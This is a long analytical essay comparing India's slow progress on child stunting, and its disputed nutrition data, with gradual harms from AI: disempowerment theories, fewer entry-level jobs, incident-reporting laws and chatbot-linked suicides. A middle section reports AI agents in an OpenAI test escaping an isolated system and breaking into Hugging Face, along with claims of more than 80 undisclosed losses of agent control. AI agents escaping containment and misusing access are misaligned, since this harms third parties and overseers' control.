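The latest fall in stunting is surprisingly fast. Stunting fell 6.2 points in the roughly 3.8 years between the midpoints of fieldwork for the fifth and sixth rounds, or about 1.6 points a year, across a period that included the pandemic. *Changes in Child Undernutrition and Overweight in India From 2006 to 2021* puts the earlier decline at 0.9 points a year between 2006 and 2016 and 0.6 points a year between 2016 and 2021.

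The acceleration looks even sharper among the youngest children. According to Narayanan and colleagues, moderate stunting among children under two fell by about 1.6 percentage points between 2016 and 2021, but severe stunting rose by about 1.3 points, so total stunting barely fell.

Sampling error cannot explain the latest drop. The fact sheets give a standard error of 0.6 per cent of the estimate, so the true rate in the surveyed population should lie between about 28.9 and 29.6 per cent. The declines in underweight and wasting, 0.3 points each, are small enough to be chance.

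The institute chose city neighbourhoods from a newer list than before, but this does not explain the fall in stunting. It sampled villages as in earlier rounds, and rural stunting fell from 37.3 to 30.9 per cent. The survey also left out Manipur, but the state is too small to affect the national rate much.

Better measurement could account for part of the fall. Small children who wriggle are hard to measure, and random errors spread out the recorded heights, which pushes extra children below the cut-off. Errors in height also produce falsely low and falsely high values of weight-for-height. Both extremes became less common in the latest survey. Severe wasting fell by 2.5 percentage points, and overweight fell from 3.4 to 1.3 per cent, although obesity was rising among adults.

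If the weight-for-height scores follow a bell curve, the shares below −3 and above +2 determine its centre and spread. For 2019–21 the equations are:

centre − 1.43 × spread = −3

centre + 1.83 × spread = 2

The earlier weight-for-height scores had a centre of about −0.8 and a spread of 1.5. In 2023–24 the centre was about −0.9 and the spread 1.3. The typical child had become slightly thinner for their height, while very thin and very heavy children had both become rarer.

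If the spread of height-for-age scores also narrowed from 1.5 to 1.3 while the average stayed at −1.45, stunting would fall from about 35.7 to 33.6 per cent. More accurate measurement could then explain about 2 of the 6 points. Explaining all 6 would require the spread to fall to 1.0, the level among healthy children, which is implausible in a country as unequal as India.

The narrower spread may also be partly real, for example if health workers were treating more severely wasted children. Corsi, Kim and colleagues found that stricter quality checks on the 2005–06 and 2015–16 surveys left their stunting and underweight estimates virtually unchanged, which suggests caution about blaming errors. Researchers would need each child's measurements from the sixth round to settle the question, but the provisional fact sheets give only averages.

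Several changes would be expected to make children taller. The share of mothers who had at least four check-ups in pregnancy rose from 58.5 to 65.2 per cent. Rotavirus vaccination, which prevents a common cause of severe diarrhoea, rose from 36.4 to 85.4 per cent of one-year-olds. More women had finished ten years of school. Veena Shatrugna, a former deputy director of India's National Institute of Nutrition, told The Wire that immunisation and better treatment may have helped by reducing illness. But the share of children reported to have had diarrhoea in the two weeks before the survey was 7.9 per cent, up from 7.3 per cent.

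If children have become taller but weigh no more for their age, they have probably been ill less often without eating much better. The adult figures support this. The share of women who were underweight rose from 18.7 to 19.7 per cent, and the share of men from 16.2 to 19.7 per cent. The men's figure needs care, because earlier rounds show an unexplained shift in men's recorded heights. *Inconsistencies in heights between NFHS-3 NFHS-4* (Janet-DHS, 2022), a post by staff of the international survey programme that had supported the NFHS, gives a change in procedure as the most likely cause.

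Trends in underweight also differed between states. In Andhra Pradesh stunting fell from 31.2 to 24.6 per cent and underweight from 29.6 to 23.2 per cent. Down To Earth's *NFHS-6* reports that in Madhya Pradesh stunting fell from 35.7 to 31.4 per cent, while underweight rose from 33 to 39.7 per cent and wasting from 18.9 to 23.8 per cent. The national average for underweight can therefore stay flat while rates in individual states rise or fall sharply.

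### How far the 1989 observation still holds

Drèze and Sen's contrast still describes India, but less starkly than in 1989. The country has had no large famine, and it responded to the hunger of 2020 within days, though unevenly. Stunting has fallen by about 19 percentage points since 2005–06, roughly a point a year. It is now just under 30 per cent, the level at which WHO classes it as "very high". At that rate, about 40 million of the 137.5 million young children in the ministry's figures are stunted.

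The contrast is stronger for wasting, or thinness. Nineteen per cent of children are wasted, almost the same share as in 2005–06, and WHO classes any rate of 15 per cent or more as "very high". Wasting is considered more urgent than stunting, but when it is this common and steady it draws no more attention.

Politicians have begun to claim credit for the fall in stunting. The health ministry's summary, as Public TV reported it, called the fall "strong evidence" of long-term improvement, and the High Commission of India, Pretoria (2026) held a press briefing in July that credited flagship welfare programmes with the survey's wider gains. The survey cannot show which programmes caused which gains. But a government that advertises its stunting rate may be embarrassed if the rate rises, and chronic undernutrition has usually not put governments under this kind of pressure.

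### Undernourishment and India's objections

In *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World* (2025), the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) put undernourishment in India at 12 per cent for 2022–24, or 172 million people. That was down from 13.7 per cent, or 195 million, in the previous year's edition, but part of the drop came from newer Indian data rather than better diets.

The undernourishment estimate depends on an assumption about how unequally people eat. In a country where the average person gets 2,500 calories a day and needs at least 1,800, FAO's type of calculation gives an undernourishment rate of about 14.5 per cent if the variation between people is 28 per cent of the average, and about 11.3 per cent if it is 25 per cent. In a population of 1.43 billion, that change in the assumption alone alters the estimate by about 45 million people.

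India's government has often attacked these figures, usually after the Global Hunger Index is published. The index combines FAO's estimate with stunting, wasting and child deaths. In 2021 it ranked India 101st of 116 countries, and the ministry responsible for children said that it relied on a four-question telephone poll. The publishers replied that they used FAO's calorie estimate, not the poll. The ministry made a better objection in 2022, when it pointed out that FAO had used a short survey of about 3,000 people to update its assumption about inequality in India. It also complained that three of the index's four components concern children and cannot represent the whole population.

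That last objection is a fair criticism of the name "hunger index", but it does not make the child figures wrong, since they come largely from India's own surveys. FAO used the small sample as a substitute because India had published no household consumption survey since the one for 2011–12.

### The surveys that went missing

Indian statisticians carried out a consumption survey in 2017–18. In November 2019 Business Standard obtained the draft report, which showed that average spending per person had fallen by 3.7 per cent in real terms since 2011–12, and by 8.8 per cent in the countryside. Rural people were spending about 10 per cent less on food. On the day the story appeared, the statistics ministry announced that it would not publish the results, citing problems with data quality and a widening gap between the survey and official production records.

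The ministry's reason had some basis, since household surveys in many countries miss some spending and the gap with national accounts had been growing for decades. But more than 200 scholars asked it to publish the data along with its doubts, so that others could judge. The next survey, for 2022–23, used a different method, with several visits to each household, so it cannot be used to show what happened in between. India has no accepted official measure of household consumption for the eleven years that included the 2016 withdrawal of most banknotes and the pandemic.

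Gaps like this make chronic undernutrition especially hard to track. A reporter in Kalahandi could find a family that had run out of rice, but could not detect a fall in stunting by visiting families. Even if a newspaper measured 400 children chosen at random, its result would be accurate only to within about 4.5 percentage points, too rough to detect several years of normal progress. The NFHS visited 679,238 households. Usually only the state pays for surveys that large, so the government being judged also controls the evidence.

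The government has sometimes been slow to release nutrition data. The NFHS had no round between 2005–06 and 2015–16, so two national elections passed without new figures from it. The Economist reported in *Of secrecy and stunting* (2015) that the government had not released the full results of a 2013–14 survey, even though they showed stunting falling to about 39 per cent.

The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told Parliament in 2024 that the National Family Health Survey runs about every three years (*Progress of the National Family Health Survey*, 2024). Fieldwork for the fifth round ended in April 2021, and the ministry released the national results seven months later, in November. Fieldwork for the sixth round ended in December 2024, and the ministry released the fact sheets seventeen months later, on 29 May 2026. A four-year-old whom the first teams measured in mid-2023 was about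 seven when the fact sheets came out.

### Disputes over the survey itself

The government and its critics have also argued over who runs the survey and what it measures. In July 2023 the health ministry suspended K. S. James, the director of the International Institute for Population Sciences, which conducts the survey. The ministry cited a complaint about irregular recruitment. The Wire's *Missing Indicators in NFHS-6 Shield Two Modi Govt Flagship Schemes From Scrutiny* links his departure to the survey's fifth round, which had shown that more than 40 per cent of households lacked clean cooking fuel and that India was not free of open defecation, despite the government's campaigns. The timing is suggestive but does not prove why the ministry suspended him.

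In the same month Shamika Ravi, a member of the prime minister's economic advisory council, argued that national surveys understated India's progress because their samples, drawn from the outdated 2011 census, included too many rural people. The problem is real, since the census due in 2021 has been delayed until 2027, but its effect on stunting is small. In the latest survey the stunting rate is 23.9 per cent in towns and 30.9 per cent in villages. Even if the urban share of children were 10 points too low, correcting it would lower the national rate by only 0.7 points.

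The latest fact sheets list 101 indicators, down from 131 in the previous round. The missing indicators include cooking fuel, household sanitation, infant mortality and anaemia. National Herald's *Why have vital indicators gone missing?* quotes public health experts who say the omissions make it harder to judge major programmes. Dropping the sanitation figure also affects research on stunting, because it breaks the series that links toilets to children's heights.

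There is a scientific case for dropping anaemia from the survey. Earlier rounds tested blood from a pricked finger, and Fortify Health's *Nutrition Evidence* notes that many researchers had questioned this method. A separate national study will estimate anaemia instead. Its figures may be better, but they will not be comparable with the fifth round's finding that 67 per cent of young children were anaemic.

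The ministry responsible for children often cites another source, the Poshan Tracker, which collects measurements taken by child-care workers. For June 2025 it showed 37.07 per cent of children stunted, 15.93 per cent underweight and 5.46 per cent wasted. The ministry presented the two sources together as evidence of improvement, but they are hard to reconcile. The tracker covered about 70 million children. If both sources were right, 48 per cent of the other 67.5 million children would be underweight, 33 per cent wasted and only 21 per cent stunted, a combination not seen in any known population of children.

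The most likely explanation is that the workers' measurements are unreliable. Workers may have poor scales or too little time, and recording a child as underweight brings more work and awkward questions from a supervisor. The tracker can help a worker monitor an individual child, but it cannot replace a survey by people who are not held responsible for the results.

### The press

The press could push the government to publish. Reporters Without Borders ranked India 140th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2014, 159th in 2024 and 151st in 2025. It cites violence against journalists, concentrated media ownership and the use of criminal law against reporters. Ministers have rejected the ranking in Parliament because, they say, it relies on a small sample, gives little weight to the fundamentals of democracy and uses an opaque method. The index depends heavily on experts' answers to a questionnaire,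 so small changes in rank mean little, and a country ranked 151st could still have many newspapers that criticise its government.

The reporting on migrants in 2020 showed that the press could still expose a sudden crisis. On 31 March the government asked the Supreme Court to bar the media from publishing reports on Covid-19 without first checking the facts with officials. The court declined to require that, but told the media to carry the official version as well. The press continued to publish pictures of the walking workers.

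Reporting on ordinary deprivation can be riskier. In August 2019 Pawan Jaiswal, a journalist in the Mirzapur district of Uttar Pradesh, filmed pupils at a government school eating flatbread with salt for their midday meal. The police opened a criminal conspiracy case against him and cleared him months later, after protests from journalists and the Press Council. His film caused a scandal because it showed that the children had not received the proper meal the law entitled them to, but it could not have shown how many of them were stunted.

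## What the Indian record suggests about slow harms from AI

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) draw a distinction similar to the one between famine and chronic undernutrition. Some mainly fear a sudden disaster, while others worry more about gradual harm, which accumulates through many small losses with no single event to mark its start. The comparison with India is an inference from separate bodies of evidence. Two of the best-known accounts of gradual harm from AI do not make it, and neither builds on Sen's work or the history of famine. One of them, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), compares gradual harm from AI with climate change and the build-up of nuclear weapons.

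### Two accounts of gradual harm

An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or irreversible decline. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls such a risk decisive if one abrupt event does the damage. The usual example is a machine far more intelligent than people that pursues some goal at their expense. She calls a risk accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock makes it collapse.

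Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Forged videos have made it hard to know what is true, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggling at home cannot cooperate or keep regional conflicts from growing into larger wars.

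This story ends in a sudden collapse, so it is closer to the Bengal famine than to stunting. Bengal had also suffered a series of smaller shocks before people starved in large numbers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a process they call gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments now depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight, and culture depends on people to create it. This gives ordinary people influence, partly through votes and purchases and partly because little can run without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI takes over more of this work, people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without a final shock, even if AI improves only in small steps and never tries to seize power.

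Indian history offers a partial example of how people without votes can influence a government. Drèze suggests that colonial officials provided famine relief partly to protect tax revenue and prevent unrest. A government that drew its revenue from automated companies and kept order with automated police would have less of either motive to keep its people alive.

A third account comes close to Sen's idea of entitlement. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to meet basic needs. Similarly, a labourer whom nobody needed to hire could not buy rice even when the shops were full. People who lose their savings can usually live on their wages, but people without wages depend on investments or public support, and therefore on the politicians who protect property and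 set benefits.

### Objections to the gradual accounts

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, although people also notice what is happening to them, disagree about what it means, organise and resist. Jedlička expects such conflicts to change the course of AI, and thinks the worst disruption may come partly from people's expectations of powerful AI.

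The Indian evidence partly supports this objection. People protested for relief work in Maharashtra and for staffed clinics in Kerala. But nearly 60 years after independence, almost half of young Indian children were still stunted, despite regular elections and a long tradition of protest. So people can fail to resist a gradual harm for generations. The failure was worst where people were poor and illiterate. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI would be better able to make themselves heard.

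*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that AI could concentrate power among a few capital owners, executives and officials, but finds little reason to think these people would lose power too if their AI systems did what they intended. They would presumably notice the danger and stop competing so hard.

India's record is much more relevant to the fear that AI could take influence away from most people, but not from those in charge, than to a harm that would eventually reach everyone. Sen blamed hunger in India on an elite that tolerated it and rarely went hungry. If those in charge kept their influence, they would have a similar reason to tolerate other people losing theirs.

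Others reply that governments can regulate the economy and culture can influence governments, so each will keep the others in check. Kulveit's *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* accepts that each claim is reasonable, but argues that all of these institutions would come to rely less on people at the same time, so each would be under more strain just as the others needed its help.

Passing responsibility to others has also slowed India's response to hunger. In Amlasol, the village council and the state's ruling party each had a political reason to leave the village to the other. Stunting depends on food, clinics, drains and girls' schooling, which several ministries handle, so each can point to the others' failures.

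### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in a computer system that was supposed to be isolated. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out of that system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, says that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets.

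OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. In August it said it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. On 10 September *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that the Senate was investigating the company. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, the Republican senator behind the inquiry, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited warnings that AI could threaten human existence. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faced the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

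Less than four months passed between the disclosure and the lawsuit, although nobody had died. The attack had a date, a named victim and an obvious culprit, so politicians and officials could easily act on it. In this respect it resembled the political trigger for famine relief.

The lawsuit also points to a slower problem. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". SGGP, citing NBC News, reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are accurate, the public did not know about roughly two-thirds of the cases, and reporters could hardly have found them without the company's records. India's journalists have the same difficulty with stunting, because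 they depend on government surveys.

### Fewer first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the most closely watched evidence of a gradual harm from AI. It uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. It finds that, after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to workers of that age in less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

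The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* put the employment gap between young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI and those in other jobs at 19 per cent. According to the Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, employment of young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed 40 per cent of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. If each group had started with 100 workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110.

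The headline figure therefore measures how far the exposed group has fallen behind, which is more than the 11 per cent of its workers it has lost compared with its own past. Drèze and Sen's comparison of Indian and Chinese death rates had the same problem, because the size of the harm depended on the standard they chose.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed many or cut their pay. Suppose a company that used to hire 20 graduates a year now hires 16. Nobody tells the other four that AI took their places, and each may think someone else interviewed better. The change may not show up in national employment figures either. The Stanford team found little difference in overall employment between the most and least exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson worries about a labour market that keeps its total employment while "quietly closing the on-ramp" for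 beginners.

It is uncertain how much of the gap AI has caused. According to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), the researchers call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the ADP figures show a larger gap than national surveys do. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had no noticeable effect on earnings or working hours up to 2024. Their data end too early to rule out a later effect, and Danish employers may behave differently from employers elsewhere.

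Rising interest rates are another possible cause, since they also discouraged hiring after 2022. But the gap remains when the Stanford team allows for exposure to interest rates and for remote work, or leaves out technology companies. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. AI probably explains some of the gap, but the evidence does not show how much.

In November 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill that would require large employers to report how many jobs they had cut or left unfilled because of AI. The reports would improve the evidence, but employers would have to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, and some would prefer not to say.

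The two American cases fit the visibility model, since voters can easily blame OpenAI for a break-in but cannot easily separate AI's effect on hiring from that of interest rates. But breaking into another company's servers is also wrong, whereas no company has a duty to hire 20 graduates a year, so officials might have reacted more strongly to the break-in even if both harms had been equally easy to see.

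### How the laws define an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

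An AI product that contributed to one death a week would pass 50 deaths within a year and still fall outside this definition. A similar rule for hunger would have missed the 300 starvation deaths that Banik found in Kalahandi, because they were spread over six months.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in 2026 brought its wording close to California's. The European Union's AI Act is broader. The table summarises the incidents that developers or providers must report.

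| Law | What they must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such harm more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of vital infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases |

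Defining incidents this way makes sense because a company cannot meet a 15-day reporting deadline unless it knows when the 15 days began, and a court cannot easily punish a company for a trend. The Famine Codes also depended on a declaration that marked the start of a crisis.

But these definitions can miss even a sudden event. The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly meet most of the Californian criteria, because nobody died and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. The claims in Bonta's lawsuit that CBS News describes rest on public nuisance and unfair competition laws much older than SB 53.

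The EU's law also covers some harms that don't come from a single event. It defines systemic risk to include foreseeable damage to "society as a whole". It bans some manipulative uses of AI, and its introduction says the harm from them may accumulate over time. The law treats software that selects job applicants or helps to dismiss workers as high-risk, so its makers have to meet safety standards before anything has gone wrong. But in 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027, and such delays are easier when nobody can point to the people they will harm.

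### Deaths linked to chatbots

Individual deaths have led to new rules for companion chatbots, programs that act as a friend or partner. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and campaigned for legislation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

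California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, a few weeks after the Raine lawsuit. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are children at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. By November 2026, according to Associated Press, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harmed children and gave adults dangerous advice. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

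In these cases, one identifiable victim had much the same effect as a starvation report in India. The victim had a name and an age, and the family could show reporters the conversations. The response to these deaths arguably achieved more than the one in Amlasol, where much of the help was short-lived, because it included a permanent law that families can enforce in court.

The law deals best with the kind of harm the boys suffered. Its rules on suicidal thoughts apply to a crisis that an operator can recognise in a conversation. The reminders to take a break are meant for slower harms, but they will not do much for a teenager who gradually stops seeing friends. That loss would be harder to sue over than a death, and parents might not agree that it was a loss.

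Legislators sometimes act without a tragedy to prompt them. In 2026 California limited employers' power to fire workers based solely on an AI system's decision. Trade unions had campaigned for such limits, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill in October 2025. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted decisions made by software alone when they seriously affect a person. These rules show that organised groups can win protection against less dramatic harms, as voters in Kerala did with clinics.

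Even so, limits on firing cannot help the four graduates whom the invented company never hired, because unlike a dismissed worker, they don't know which employer was responsible or when it happened. Such limits might even make employers a little more cautious about hiring if they expect dismissing people to be harder.

### How far the comparison holds

Chronic undernutrition has tested remedies, though experts still argue about which work best, and India's stunting rate is slowly falling. The difficulty has been getting governments to do enough of what they already know how to do.

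Gradual harm from AI may be moving in the opposite direction. The gap for young workers widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, according to Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. One year's change is too little to project forward, and the gap could narrow again if companies find they need to train beginners as future experts. But no country has tested a remedy for a general loss of human influence, so better political incentives alone would not be enough.

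AI could also change society much faster than hunger did. thezvi's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" only means slow compared with a sudden takeover, and that the process might take a few years. India's latest National Family Health Survey took almost three years from the start of fieldwork to its first results. A survey of AI's effects that took as long might start soon after the harm began and still publish its first results after most of the harm had happened.

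Stunting is hard to reverse after the age of two, but the rate can still fall because children born later can avoid it. The labour market may recover similarly. Graduates who cannot find a first job in 2026 might earn less for years, but employers could still hire the class of 2030. Citizens' influence over governments might not recover this way. If a state no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes, those born later would start with no more influence than their parents had.

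Stunting is also an imperfect parallel because people choose to use AI. A student may like a chatbot's help, and a small business may survive because software does its accounts. A better Indian parallel is the government's high support prices for grain around 2000, which many anti-poverty activists defended even though the prices made food more expensive for landless labourers. A harm that comes with benefits is harder to oppose, and a government that tried to prevent it would be taking something away from voters.

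The comparison with India may also make the political outlook seem too bleak. The first workers affected by AI include young programmers and office staff, whose parents read newspapers and write to politicians. If Sen was right that India's elite ignored hunger because it affected other people, harm to educated workers would probably get more attention.

Political leverage is the most important difference. Hungry Indians kept the vote, though poverty and illiteracy made it hard to use well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could make even educated people's votes matter less, because governments would need voters less. If they are right, the Indian record is too hopeful a guide, since public pressure, the main thing that worked in India, would be weakening. If Jedlička is right, people will resist long before that point.

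### What might carry over from India

The simplest lesson is to have someone independent measure a slow harm regularly. Stanford now publishes monthly indicators of employment, much more often than India conducts nutrition surveys. But its payroll data belong to a private company that could stop sharing them. The researchers estimated how exposed each job is to AI partly from Anthropic's index of how people use its AI model, Claude. The index is useful, but a company that sells AI should not be the only source of evidence on what AI does to jobs. A government could collect payroll data by law and publish them on fixed dates, even when the results were embarrassing.

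The Indian government's delays over nutrition data suggest that measurement alone may achieve little, so a rule could also set a threshold at which the government has to act. A state could, for example, promise paid apprenticeships once young workers' employment in exposed jobs had fallen by 15 per cent. On the Stanford figures, the gap of 19 per cent would trigger the promise, but the loss of 11 per cent would not. Politicians and lobbyists would fight over how to define the fall. Kasirzadeh wants regulators to watch for critical thresholds but does not say where to set them.

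Bihar's delay in declaring a famine in 1967 shows that a threshold is not enough if a politician has to declare that a crisis has reached it. A rule that released the money automatically would leave less room for delay, though a legislature could still repeal it.

The labour test in the Famine Codes judged need by how many people came for work. A government could do something similar by offering every young person a paid training place at a modest wage. A rush of applicants would show that employers had stopped hiring beginners, whether the cause was AI or interest rates. The scheme might be expensive, and it would attract some people who would otherwise have gone to college. This kind of test could not detect a loss of political influence, because people would not come forward to report it.

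India's right-to-food case suggests turning a vague goal into an entitlement people can recognise and claim, such as a school meal. A law could similarly give people the right to an explanation and a review by a person when software refuses them a loan, a job or a benefit.

Such a right is easy to satisfy on paper. A clerk who must review 400 recommendations in a working day of less than seven hours has about a minute for each. The office could prove that a human had approved every decision even though the software had in effect made them all.

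Someone also needs to be responsible for the result. SB 53 sends incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. It makes sense to report an AI attack on a power station there, but it would be strange to report a slow fall in hiring to the same office. Kasirzadeh proposes centralised controls for the most advanced AI and a network of regulators that would each watch one part of society and share their data. The network suits the variety of gradual harms, but it could recreate the problem in Amlasol.

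One named body could therefore collect the regulators' findings, publish them every year and require the government to reply by a fixed date. India's Supreme Court appointed two commissioners with a similar role. The body would need protection from the ministers it criticised. Whatever the reason, the suspension of the director of India's survey institute shows how easily a government can remove such an official.

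If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these rules would be easiest to pass now, while employers still need workers and governments still need their taxes. But the harm is also hardest to prove now. If voters treated such rules the way American voters treated disaster preparation in Healy and Malhotra's study, a politician who acted early would probably gain few votes.
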